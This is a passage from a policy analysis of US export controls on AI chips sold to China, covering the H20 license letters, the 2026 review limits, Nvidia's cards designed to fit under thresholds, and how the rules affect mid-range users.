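BIS closed the H20 gap with an is-informed letter, leaving the control list unchanged. Such a letter imposes a license requirement on the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it. Nvidia said in a securities filing that the government had informed it of the requirement on 9 April 2025. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. It applied to sales to China, the other D:5 countries and companies based in any of them. AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI308, another data-center chip for the Chinese market.

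Neither filing gave numerical limits. The figures in circulation come from a *Financial Times* report that Intel had told its Chinese customers which chips would now need a license. A chip needed one if it reached any of these:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth;
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined.

These figures are second-hand, but Nvidia's later products fit them. The RTX 5090 D V2, which Nvidia released in China four months after the letters, has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second.

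The H20's memory is almost three times as fast as the memory limit allows. Its links run at about 1,030 gigabytes per second, including the ordinary server slot. That is just under the link limit, so the memory brought the chip under control. The combined limit prevents a designer from keeping both memory and link speeds just below their separate limits. BIS's original 2022 test also included link speed.

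According to Nvidia's filing, the government's stated worry was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That would explain why the limits cover links between chips as well as memory, since a supercomputer has to move data quickly from one chip to another. The stated worry did not include running trained models, the use in which the H20 has the clearest advantage.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million.

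BIS can act within days by sending a letter, but the letter binds only its recipients. A chipmaker that has not received one can lawfully sell a chip with the same memory, and a distributor cannot look up the limits in the regulations.

### The reversal that summer

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. AMD made a similar announcement about the MI308 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by describing the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H20 beats the H100 on memory, though Lutnick's ranking may be fair by computing speed. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, objected in a letter to Lutnick that the chip was especially good at running models.

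BIS began to issue licenses in August, and President Trump said that the two companies would pay the government 15 percent of the resulting revenue. The license requirement remained. Few sales followed, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 limits

After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

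The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth a condition of the case-by-case review described earlier, which applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is a fast version of it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
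|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The bandwidth limit is 8 percent above the MI325X's bandwidth, and the TPP limit is even closer to that chip's TPP. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. BIS gives no technical reason for either number, but it seems to have set them to include its two named examples and exclude Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

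Total DRAM bandwidth includes memory inside the chip's package and memory outside it, such as the graphics memory on a card. It excludes only memory that the chip reaches over a link whose speed already counts as "interconnect bandwidth". Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, but the January rule sets no limit on it, whereas the April letters reportedly did.

### A change in review, not in coverage

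The January limits affect only the review of license applications. The H200 is still in 3A090.a, and shipping one to Shanghai without a license is illegal, as it was in 2025. The B200 is also in 3A090.a, but an application to sell it to China faces a presumption of denial.

The limits do not bring any new chips under control either. If Nvidia raised the H20's memory bandwidth to 10,000 gigabytes per second and left the processor unchanged, the chip would still be outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Nvidia would have to apply for a license only if it received a letter such as the one from April 2025.

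### What an applicant has to show

The applicant must supply the certification described earlier or commit to supplying it before export. BIS's terms on U.S. supply, security and testing are more extensive than a short list suggests.

**U.S. availability and supply.** The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The regulation itself does not repeat that date, but it requires the applicant to state how many units it has shipped to U.S. customers, which determines the cap on sales to China and Macau. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to U.S. users since the launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have an allowance of zero. The cap therefore favors exporting a standard American product over making a slower version for China, whereas the earlier TPP limits encouraged Nvidia to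 make such a version, the H20.

The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. This would help BIS notice if a manufacturer had adjusted a product to fit the limits.

The applicant describes the buyer's physical security and lists the cloud customers who will use the chips remotely from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. If the buyer is itself a cloud provider, the applicant must also verify that the buyer will share the weights of models trained on the chips only with those named in the license, unless BIS agrees otherwise.

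That last condition could be hard to keep. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS would probably also struggle to find out which chips Alibaba had used.

The testing laboratory may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

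TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can export them to China. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, AsiaOne reports. Critics had argued that the government's 15 percent share of H20 revenue amounted to a tax on exports, which the U.S. Constitution forbids, but that objection doesn't apply to a tariff on imports.

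### Licenses and deliveries so far

The United States has approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the limit at 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Deliveries were slow to start. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to be the explanation. Li (2026), in *US licenses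 widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, pointed to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Each company's chips have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the amount of remote computing that now triggers a license requirement. That month, Nvidia still left China out of its data-center revenue forecast (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

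Sales then rose briefly. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, but the Chinese government has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on U.S. technology.

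Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. U.S. export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already been exported, and moving them to the mainland now depends mainly on Beijing.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips, and Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

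## How do manufacturers design cards to fit the limits?

Most of the limits are published numbers. A manufacturer can take a chip it already makes, lower the one figure that puts it over a limit, and sell the slower version in China without a license. Nvidia has done this after almost every rule change since 2022, altering at least eight products besides the H20.

Such a version costs little to develop, because chipmakers already sell imperfect dies. A large die often has some faulty cores, so Nvidia includes spares and switches the faulty ones off. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H100's die has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells it with either 16,896 or 14,592 working. For China, Nvidia can use the same die and switch off more cores, cap the speed of the Tensor Cores, disconnect some of the links to other chips, or fit less or slower memory.

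### Eight altered products

| Original | Version for China | Figure that Nvidia cut | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A800 (2022) | Links between chips: 600 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H100 SXM | H800 (2023) | Links between chips: 900 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| L4 | L2 (2023) | TPP: 1,940 to about 1,544 | 1,600 |
| L40 | L20 (2023) | Performance density: 4.76 to 3.14 | 3.2 |
| RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D (2023) | TPP: about 5,285 to 4,708 | 4,800 |
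| RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D (2025) | TPP: 6,704 to 4,750 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D V2 (2025) | Memory bandwidth: 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s | 1,400 GB/s |
| RTX Pro 6000 | RTX Pro 6000D (2025) | Memory bandwidth: 1,792 to 1,398 GB/s | 1,400 GB/s |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links totaling at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore kept the A800 and H800 as fast as the A100 and H100 at AI arithmetic but disconnected some of their links. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and the A800 has eight. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed from the H100's 67 TFLOPS to about 1, which the limits on chips did not require, possibly because of the separate supercomputer rule.

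When BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, both chips came under control, and Nvidia had to start cutting computing speed. Its RTX 5090 D comes close to the limit. Nvidia advertises the card at 2,375 AI TOPS, a sparse 4-bit rate.

1. Halving 2,375 gives a dense rate of 1,187.5 TOPS.
2. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1 percent below the limit.

The RTX 5090 D has the same number of cores and the same memory as the RTX 5090. Its peak AI speed is 29 percent lower, but it is nearly as fast in games. For the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia instead switched off 11 percent of the RTX 4090's cores, and said the card was about 5 percent slower in games.

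The April 2025 letters then restricted the RTX 5090 D because its memory bandwidth exceeded their limit, reportedly 1,400 gigabytes per second. A card's memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second is the number of data lines to its memory times the speed of each line in gigabits per second, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes.

1. The RTX 5090 D has 512 lines at 28 gigabits per second: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 gigabytes per second.
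2. The V2 has 384 lines at the same speed: 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 gigabytes per second.

Removing a quarter of the memory chips also reduced the card's capacity from 32 to 24 gigabytes.

The last six products in the table are within about 4 percent of a limit, and the RTX Pro 6000D is within 0.2 percent. An owner could easily push products this close past the limit. A 2 percent increase in clock speed would take an RTX 4090 D past 4,800, and Nvidia said at the card's launch that owners could overclock it. Overclocking does not change the card's classification, which depends on the manufacturer's rating.

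Designing a chip for China guarantees neither U.S. export approval nor sales. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had made a slower AI chip for Chinese customers, but that the Commerce Department still considered it too powerful to sell without a license. The RTX Pro 6000D sold poorly in 2025, and that September Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to cancel their orders.

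### The RTX Pro 5500

Demand was very different for the next such card, the RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition, which Nvidia added to its website in September 2026. Lilly (2026) did not know of a press release for it (*NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, the card uses the same die as the RTX 5090, with the same 170 of 192 core groups active. It has 84 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on the RTX 5090. The only earlier Nvidia card with 84 gigabytes was the RTX Pro 6000D.

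ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million. Nvidia told buyers it could not guarantee delivery. One of Reuters' sources said partners might get 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most three million cards for all customers worldwide in 2027.

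Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a lower estimate. One percent of $70 billion would buy about 61,000 cards. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the figure of six million probably overstates real demand. But Chinese companies have few alternatives. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes compliant cards and rented computing abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia hardware, and both are in short supply.

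### Is its memory under the limit?

Nvidia lists the card's memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, the same as the RTX Pro 6000D's and just under the reported limit of 1,400. The card's server slot adds about 128, for a total of about 1,526, also under the reported combined limit of 1,700.

Nvidia almost certainly chose the figure deliberately. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) lists 416 data lines for the card, as does PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards. Lilly suspects that PNY's number is a typo for 448, which would fit 84 gigabytes better. At 28 gigabits per second per line, 416 lines would supply 1,456 gigabytes per second and 448 would supply 1,568. Both are over 1,400, so Nvidia must have slowed the memory to about 27 gigabits per second if the card has 416 lines, or 25 if it has 448. The RTX 5090 and RTX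 Pro 6000 both run their memory at 28. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* lists 512 lines and 1,792 gigabytes per second for the latter.

### What is its TPP?

The card's TPP is not known. Nvidia advertises an AI TOPS figure for its other workstation cards of this generation, but none has turned up for the RTX Pro 5500. An estimate can start from the number of cores, 21,760:

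| Card | Cores | TPP | TPP of 21,760 cores at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5000 | 14,080 | 4,128 | about 6,400 |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 6,704 | 6,704 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 24,064 | 8,000 | about 7,200 |
| RTX 5090 D | 21,760 | 4,750 | 4,750 |

The figures for the RTX Pro 5000 come from a data sheet by NVIDIA (2026), and the TPP of the RTX Pro 6000 comes from the 4,000 sparse TOPS that Nvidia advertises on its product page. If the RTX Pro 5500 runs its Tensor Cores at the usual speed, its TPP is well above 4,800. But Nvidia can bring a card with the same number of cores under the limit without switching any off, as the last row shows. If it advertises the RTX Pro 5500 at less than 2,400 AI TOPS, it has done so again.

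### Which legal route does it use?

Reuters calls the card "export-compliant". Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* goes further and calls it "fully compliant", while other press reports have the sales still waiting for a decision in Washington. The classification depends on the missing TPP and on whether BIS regards the card as a data-center product:

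| TPP | If it is a workstation card | If it is a data-center card |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 4,800 | Outside 3A090, so no license or notice on this ground | 3A090.a, so a license |
| About 6,400 to 7,200 | 3A090.a, but eligible for License Exception NAC after 25 days' notice | 3A090.a, so a license |

The conflicting reports could both be accurate if Nvidia is relying on NAC, because the card would be eligible but each buyer would still have to wait for BIS to confirm its sale. The memory bandwidth does not distinguish the two rows. A license requirement from an is-informed letter would normally rule out NAC, so Nvidia had reason to stay under 1,400 in either case.

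The size of the orders suggests that the cards fall in the top row. BIS would be unlikely to confirm a NAC notice for a million cards for an internet company, so a buyer planning on that scale presumably believes that no review is needed. But this is an inference from the buyers' behavior, and they may only be hoping that no review is needed.

The right-hand column could also apply, since BIS might decide that the card is for data centers. Nvidia says it designed the card for rack-mounted workstations, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), which also reports an option for liquid cooling. Rack mounting alone does not settle whether it is a data center card, and its name and four monitor sockets support Nvidia's description of it as a workstation card. If BIS did decide that it was for data centers, lowering its TPP to 4,750 would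 not be enough, because its performance density would still put it in the higher class, as with the RTX 5090 D V2. It would need a TPP below 2,400 to escape both classes.

Even a card outside 3A090 can need a license under the supercomputer rule. Judging by the 32-bit speeds of the RTX Pro 5000 and 6000, about 1,800 to 2,000 RTX Pro 5500s in one hall would reach that rule's threshold, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered many times that number. It is not publicly known how Nvidia and BIS apply the rule to these orders. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that a Tencent facility using H20s very likely breached the same rule.

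### How far behind are the chips under the limits?

In the most systematic estimate, Del Sozzo and colleagues checked 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs against the 2022 and 2025 limits. For each year, they compared the highest TPP of any chip on the market with the highest TPP of any chip Nvidia could export to China.

| Rules | Best exportable chip | Best chip's lead in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
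| 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| 2025, with licensed sales of the H200 | H200 | 3.54 times |

The first and last gaps are identical because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP. The best chip in each case is the B300, for which the study seems to use a TPP of about 56,000. Nvidia's rounded rating of 60,000 would widen the gaps slightly, to 3.8 and 25 times.

Cost matters too, since a buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. The study found that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on H200s.

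The figure of 23.6 overstates the gap for Chinese buyers because the study covers only data-center GPUs and leaves out every workstation and gaming card. The RTX 5090 D had a TPP of 4,750, twice the H20's, so using it as the best exportable chip would halve the gap to about 12. The study acknowledges that its comparison also ignores memory and uses theoretical peaks instead of measured speeds.

Peak figures are a poor guide to what a skilled team can do with a restricted chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. To cope with slow connections, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 core groups, or about 15 percent, for moving data. That is a much smaller loss than one might expect from the cut in link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

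### Training on the H20

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that hardware-centric export controls are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model released in November 2024 that performed about as well as leading open models of the time. Tencent reported in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s.

The researchers checked this against the published training code. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced in the A100's generation. It also let chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia officially supports only on data-center GPUs. These details indicate modern Nvidia data-center GPUs, eight to a server, which fits the H20 but also the A100 and H100. The only evidence that the chips were H20s is therefore Tencent's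 own statement, and Tencent had an obvious reason to name a chip it could legally buy.

The paper does not report how many H20s Tencent used or for how long. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Tencent says the model uses 52 billion weights for each token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, training would take roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, either 10,000 H20s or 1,500 H100s could finish in about six weeks.

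The case shows that a company can train a strong model on chips under the limit if it can afford nearly seven times as many. Gupta and colleagues are right that better software reduces the number of chips a developer needs. But efficient methods, such as using only part of a model for each token, also work on chips above the limit, so they do not by themselves close the gap between the two kinds of chip.

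Nvidia's drivers stop gaming cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware can do so. In 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that restored the function on the RTX 4090. If a manufacturer meets an export limit through software alone, a buyer may therefore be able to undo the change. Reducing the hardware's capabilities is safer but not foolproof. Chinese workshops have moved RTX 4090 dies onto new circuit boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

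### Two readings of the same cards

Nvidia designs cards to sit just below the limits, but this is weak evidence for or against the limits, because a company that wants to sell as much as it lawfully can will do the same wherever BIS draws the line. Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs when the orders for the RTX Pro 5500 became public (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

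The cards can be read as evidence that the limit works as written. BIS published a maximum and Nvidia complied with it, much as a carmaker builds an engine to meet an emissions limit. The RTX 5090 D supports this reading, because it lost 29 percent of its AI speed and gamers hardly noticed. The government has at times rejected this view. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D later that month, after what it called extensive talks with the government, and BIS did not restrict it.

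The other reading is that the limits measure the wrong thing, since manufacturers give up only what BIS counts. The A800 and H800 are the clearest examples, and BIS effectively conceded the point when it rewrote the rule a year later. With the RTX Pro 5500, the uncounted feature is memory capacity, which no processor limit restricts. A 70-gigabyte language model needs three RTX 5090s but fits on a single RTX Pro 5500, with room for eight conversations of 10,000 tokens. If memory bandwidth were the only constraint, the card could generate about 135 tokens per second across those eight conversations, while an H100, which has less memory and room for only six, could generate about 250.

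The first reading is therefore stronger for training, and the second for running finished models. Like the L4, the RTX Pro 5500 lacks the fast links needed to train a large model. It has more than half the performance of an H100 when generating text. If its TPP is below 4,800, a buyer in Shanghai may not need a license for it.

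## Which mid-range uses are caught, and is that a flaw?

A control is over-inclusive if it covers products or uses that do not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive if it leaves out ones that do. The chip limits have both faults, since they cover the small L4 but not the much faster RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell. How much over-inclusion matters depends on its effect on the user, which can be a refused sale, a delay, a notice to BIS or only some paperwork.

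### How ordinary products come under the limits

The limits are fixed numbers, so ordinary products can grow past them, as server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most business software, have started to do. BIS left them out of its examples of 3A090 chips but included them in its examples for the less restrictive 3A991.p. In *A Growing Yard*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, infers that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the limits for years. Intel and others have since added circuits that multiply matrices, so that a server can run AI models without a separate accelerator. CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon CPUs appeared to need a notice to BIS before export to China, and that three CPUs from the start-up Tachyum might need a full license.

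CPU data sheets rarely give a figure in TOPS, so the exporter has to calculate it. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, released in late 2023, has 64 cores, and each can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle.

1. With all cores boosted to 2.9 billion cycles per second, 64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion is about 380 TOPS.
2. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 3,040.
3. The two dies measure about 1,526 square millimeters together, so the density is about 2.0, which puts the chip in 3A090.b.

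At the chip's base speed of 1.9 GHz, its TPP would be about 1,990, outside both classes. CSET notes that BIS has not said which speed to use. The definition uses the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the boost speed. By the same method, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, released less than a year later, has a TPP of about 6,700 and falls in the higher class.

The density limits cause a separate problem because they penalize chips that use silicon efficiently, such as the L4. Engineers normally want a small die, which is cheaper to make. August Ning's Princeton thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), calls the rules "counterintuitive" to the way architects usually design chips.

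TPP also doesn't reflect how the buyer uses the chip. Games run mostly on a card's ordinary cores, but the Tensor Cores determine its classification. Gupta and colleagues make the related objection that performance thresholds don't account for the intended use of the models developers train on the chips. BIS can't learn the buyer's use from a data sheet, so it has to ask, as it does in the notice procedure and in license applications.

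### What coverage costs each kind of user

The table assumes a civilian buyer in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List. It covers only the 3A090 and 4A090 rules.

| Use | Example of a covered product | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | RTX 4090 | No ordinary retail sales; a slightly slower version instead |
| Rendering | RTX 6000 Ada | Notice and a 25-day wait |
| Computer-aided design | Usually none | Usually none |
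| Medical imaging | RTX 6000 Ada sold as a separate card | Notice and a 25-day wait for the card; probably only classification work for a complete scanner |
| Scientific simulation | H100 | License application, with possible refusal |
| University AI research | RTX 4090 | Notice and a 25-day wait |
| Vehicles and robots | None among Nvidia's main robot computers | None yet |
| Small-scale inference | L4 | License application, with possible refusal |
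| Small-scale inference on a CPU | Xeon Platinum 8592+ | Notice and a 25-day wait |

Newer cards can be harder to buy than the table suggests. The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 exceed the memory limit reportedly set by the April 2025 letters, so Nvidia itself would probably need a license to sell them in China.

### Gaming, rendering and design

Before the 2023 rule, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warned that a limit based only on computing power could catch gaming GPUs. The CNAS article that quoted him, *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, put the gaming GPU market at $40 billion a year. BIS dropped its link-speed test, as he had expected, but exempted chips below 4,800 that are not for data centers. Game consoles and smartphones stayed outside the controls, according to TweakTown's *US government restricts NVIDIA H800, A800 AI GPUs to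 China*.

Among Nvidia's standard gaming cards up to the RTX 50 series, only the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 reach 4,800. A Chinese gamer who wanted an RTX 4090 could buy the slightly slower 4090 D, which is a small loss. The cost to Nvidia of developing and stocking a second product is harder to judge.

In September 2026 Nvidia complained that the controls cover gaming products "released nearly half a decade ago." The oldest such card over the limit, the RTX 4090, went on sale just under four years earlier, in October 2022. A product can therefore stay under control long after faster ones have replaced it. The RTX 4090's age doesn't show that it is harmless, though, since Chinese workshops still convert the cards for AI work.

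The controls don't affect most computer-aided design. An engineer who models car parts rarely needs more than a mid-range workstation card, and the RTX PRO 5000 and all slower cards in its series are exempt. Film rendering is more likely to be affected because a large scene has to fit in the card's memory. But a studio that doesn't want to wait 25 days for an RTX 6000 Ada can buy an RTX PRO 5000, which has at least as much memory.

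Firms whose designers log in to graphics cards on a central server are worse off, because they often use data-center cards. Exporting the L40 requires a notice and exporting the L40S requires a license, though the designers do the same work as they would on a desktop.

### Scanners, cars and robots

CT and MRI scanners often use GPUs to turn raw measurements into images. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS whether an appliance with a controlled chip inside counted as a "computer" under 4A090. BIS replied that the entry covers only general-purpose computers, not products such as DNA sequencers and network security appliances. The exporter should classify such an appliance as if it had neither the controlled chip nor any encryption. By that reasoning, a complete MRI scanner is also outside 4A090, although BIS did not mention scanners.

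The answer doesn't help a company that ships the computing parts separately. Nvidia's IGX Orin, a computer for medical devices and factory machines, is available with an RTX 6000 Ada. A scanner maker would need to use the notice procedure to import that card for its factory in Shanghai, but the same card could enter China inside a finished scanner without a notice. The EAR's exception for servicing and replacing faulty parts should cover many repairs for hospitals.

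Chips for cars and robots are close to the limit. Nvidia rates its Jetson T5000, a computer module for robots, at 2,070 TFLOPS, a sparse 4-bit figure. That gives it a TPP of 4,140, and it is exempt because it is not for data centers. A successor 16 percent faster would reach the limit of 4,800. A robot maker could then need to file a notice for each importer of the module, although a finished robot might still be exempt as an appliance.

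CSET's list of controlled chips includes Tesla's D1, but Tesla built the D1 to train driving software in a data center, so it is a poor example of a vehicle chip covered by accident.

### Simulation and university research

Weather models and airflow simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which normally doesn't affect a chip's TPP. The limits can therefore block a chip that is of little use for this work and allow a better one. Nvidia's V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it is outside both classes. It does about 7.8 TFLOPS at 64 bits, several times as many as the tightly controlled B300.

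A restriction on scientific computing is not necessarily over-inclusive, because weapons designers run simulations too, and a missile laboratory may want the same machine as a civilian weather center in Shanghai. One commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems mainly use older, domestically made chips. BIS agreed that some weapons may not need advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design weapons do.

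The supercomputer rule adds to the burden. A commenter complained that it could stop the shipment of a standard laptop if someone "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that its definition of a supercomputer has clear technical parameters, but this does not answer the point about the laptop. It also asked the public whether commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition, and how to distinguish those that serve foreign governments from purely commercial ones.

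Gupta and colleagues note that RTX 4090s are common in academic AI labs, and that labs with little money often look for the most memory per dollar. A Shanghai university could import RTX 4090s after a notice, unless the military-user rules or the Entity List prevented it. Several large Chinese technical universities are on that list.

Chinese students in the United States face fewer obstacles. BIS's 2023 rule kept an exclusion for "deemed exports," the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. Under the chip rules, a professor can therefore share covered technology with a Chinese student without a license, although other export controls may apply. BIS asked companies what would happen if it ended the exclusion.

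### Running small models

The L4 is the best example of a mid-range product that the controls seriously burden. An online shop in Shanghai that wanted 20 L4s to sort product photos would need a license. Its supplier could seek the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, but would have to provide the same certifications and independent testing as for a shipment of H200s. The 20 cards have a total TPP of 38,800, about the same as two and a half H200s.

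The shop would probably buy uncontrolled L20s instead. The control therefore does little to stop the shop, and its main cost may be Nvidia's lost L4 sales. A buyer whose small server has room only for a 72-watt card has a stronger complaint.

### What companies told BIS

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it wanted the controls to be "as focused as possible" and pointed to the new .z paragraphs. These made it easier to tell which products were covered, but the rule that added them also extended controls to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600.

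Another commenter objected that 4A090 covers civilian computers containing even one controlled chip, and proposed exempting them unless the seller had installed the chip to evade the rule. BIS refused because buyers could import controlled chips inside computers. That seems right for servers, where removing a card takes minutes. BIS was more accommodating on telecommunications equipment, saying it had not intended to cover routers and switches, but it warned that the encryption entries might still cover some of them.

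SIA's later complaints were more technical. In March 2025 the trade group asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors from the presumption that a chip made by a foundry is a data-center AI chip, arguing that such small chips are unlikely to be useful for training. But at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a ten-billion-transistor chip would have a TPP of about 1,980 and a very high performance density, which would put it in the higher class. SIA anticipated part of this objection by offering to limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent capability, such as fast links between dies.

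SIA's case is stronger on prototypes. Small companies and university groups often share a "multi-project wafer," on which a foundry makes a few hundred copies of each design. SIA proposed exempting these wafers, or at least easing the packaging requirements for up to 600 dies or ten wafers per user. It also identified a circular requirement. If the designer has no approved or authorized status, the foundry may need a packaging company's statement about the finished chip before it can send that company the wafer to be packaged. These requirements add paperwork and delay for chips that nobody could use to build an AI cluster.

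In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo makes such complaints part of a wider argument that a policy meant for a narrow set of critical technologies has spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries.

### Could BIS use narrower criteria?

In 2023, BIS asked whether chips could qualify for an exemption if their hardware prevented them from working together in large numbers. In its example, up to 256 accelerators could exchange data freely, but data could enter or leave the group at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips would identify one another with cryptographic signatures and keep the keys in tamperproof hardware.

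A group of 256 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak, would need about 12 years to repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Linking several groups would help little with ordinary training methods, since each 16-bit update to a 70-billion-weight model fills 140 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to send. Methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the restriction, and the restriction would hardly affect running finished models, because text takes up very little data. The exemption would therefore suit an engineering firm or a university, but would still allow the uses of trained models that worry BIS. BIS's February 2025 text of 3A090 contained no such exemption.

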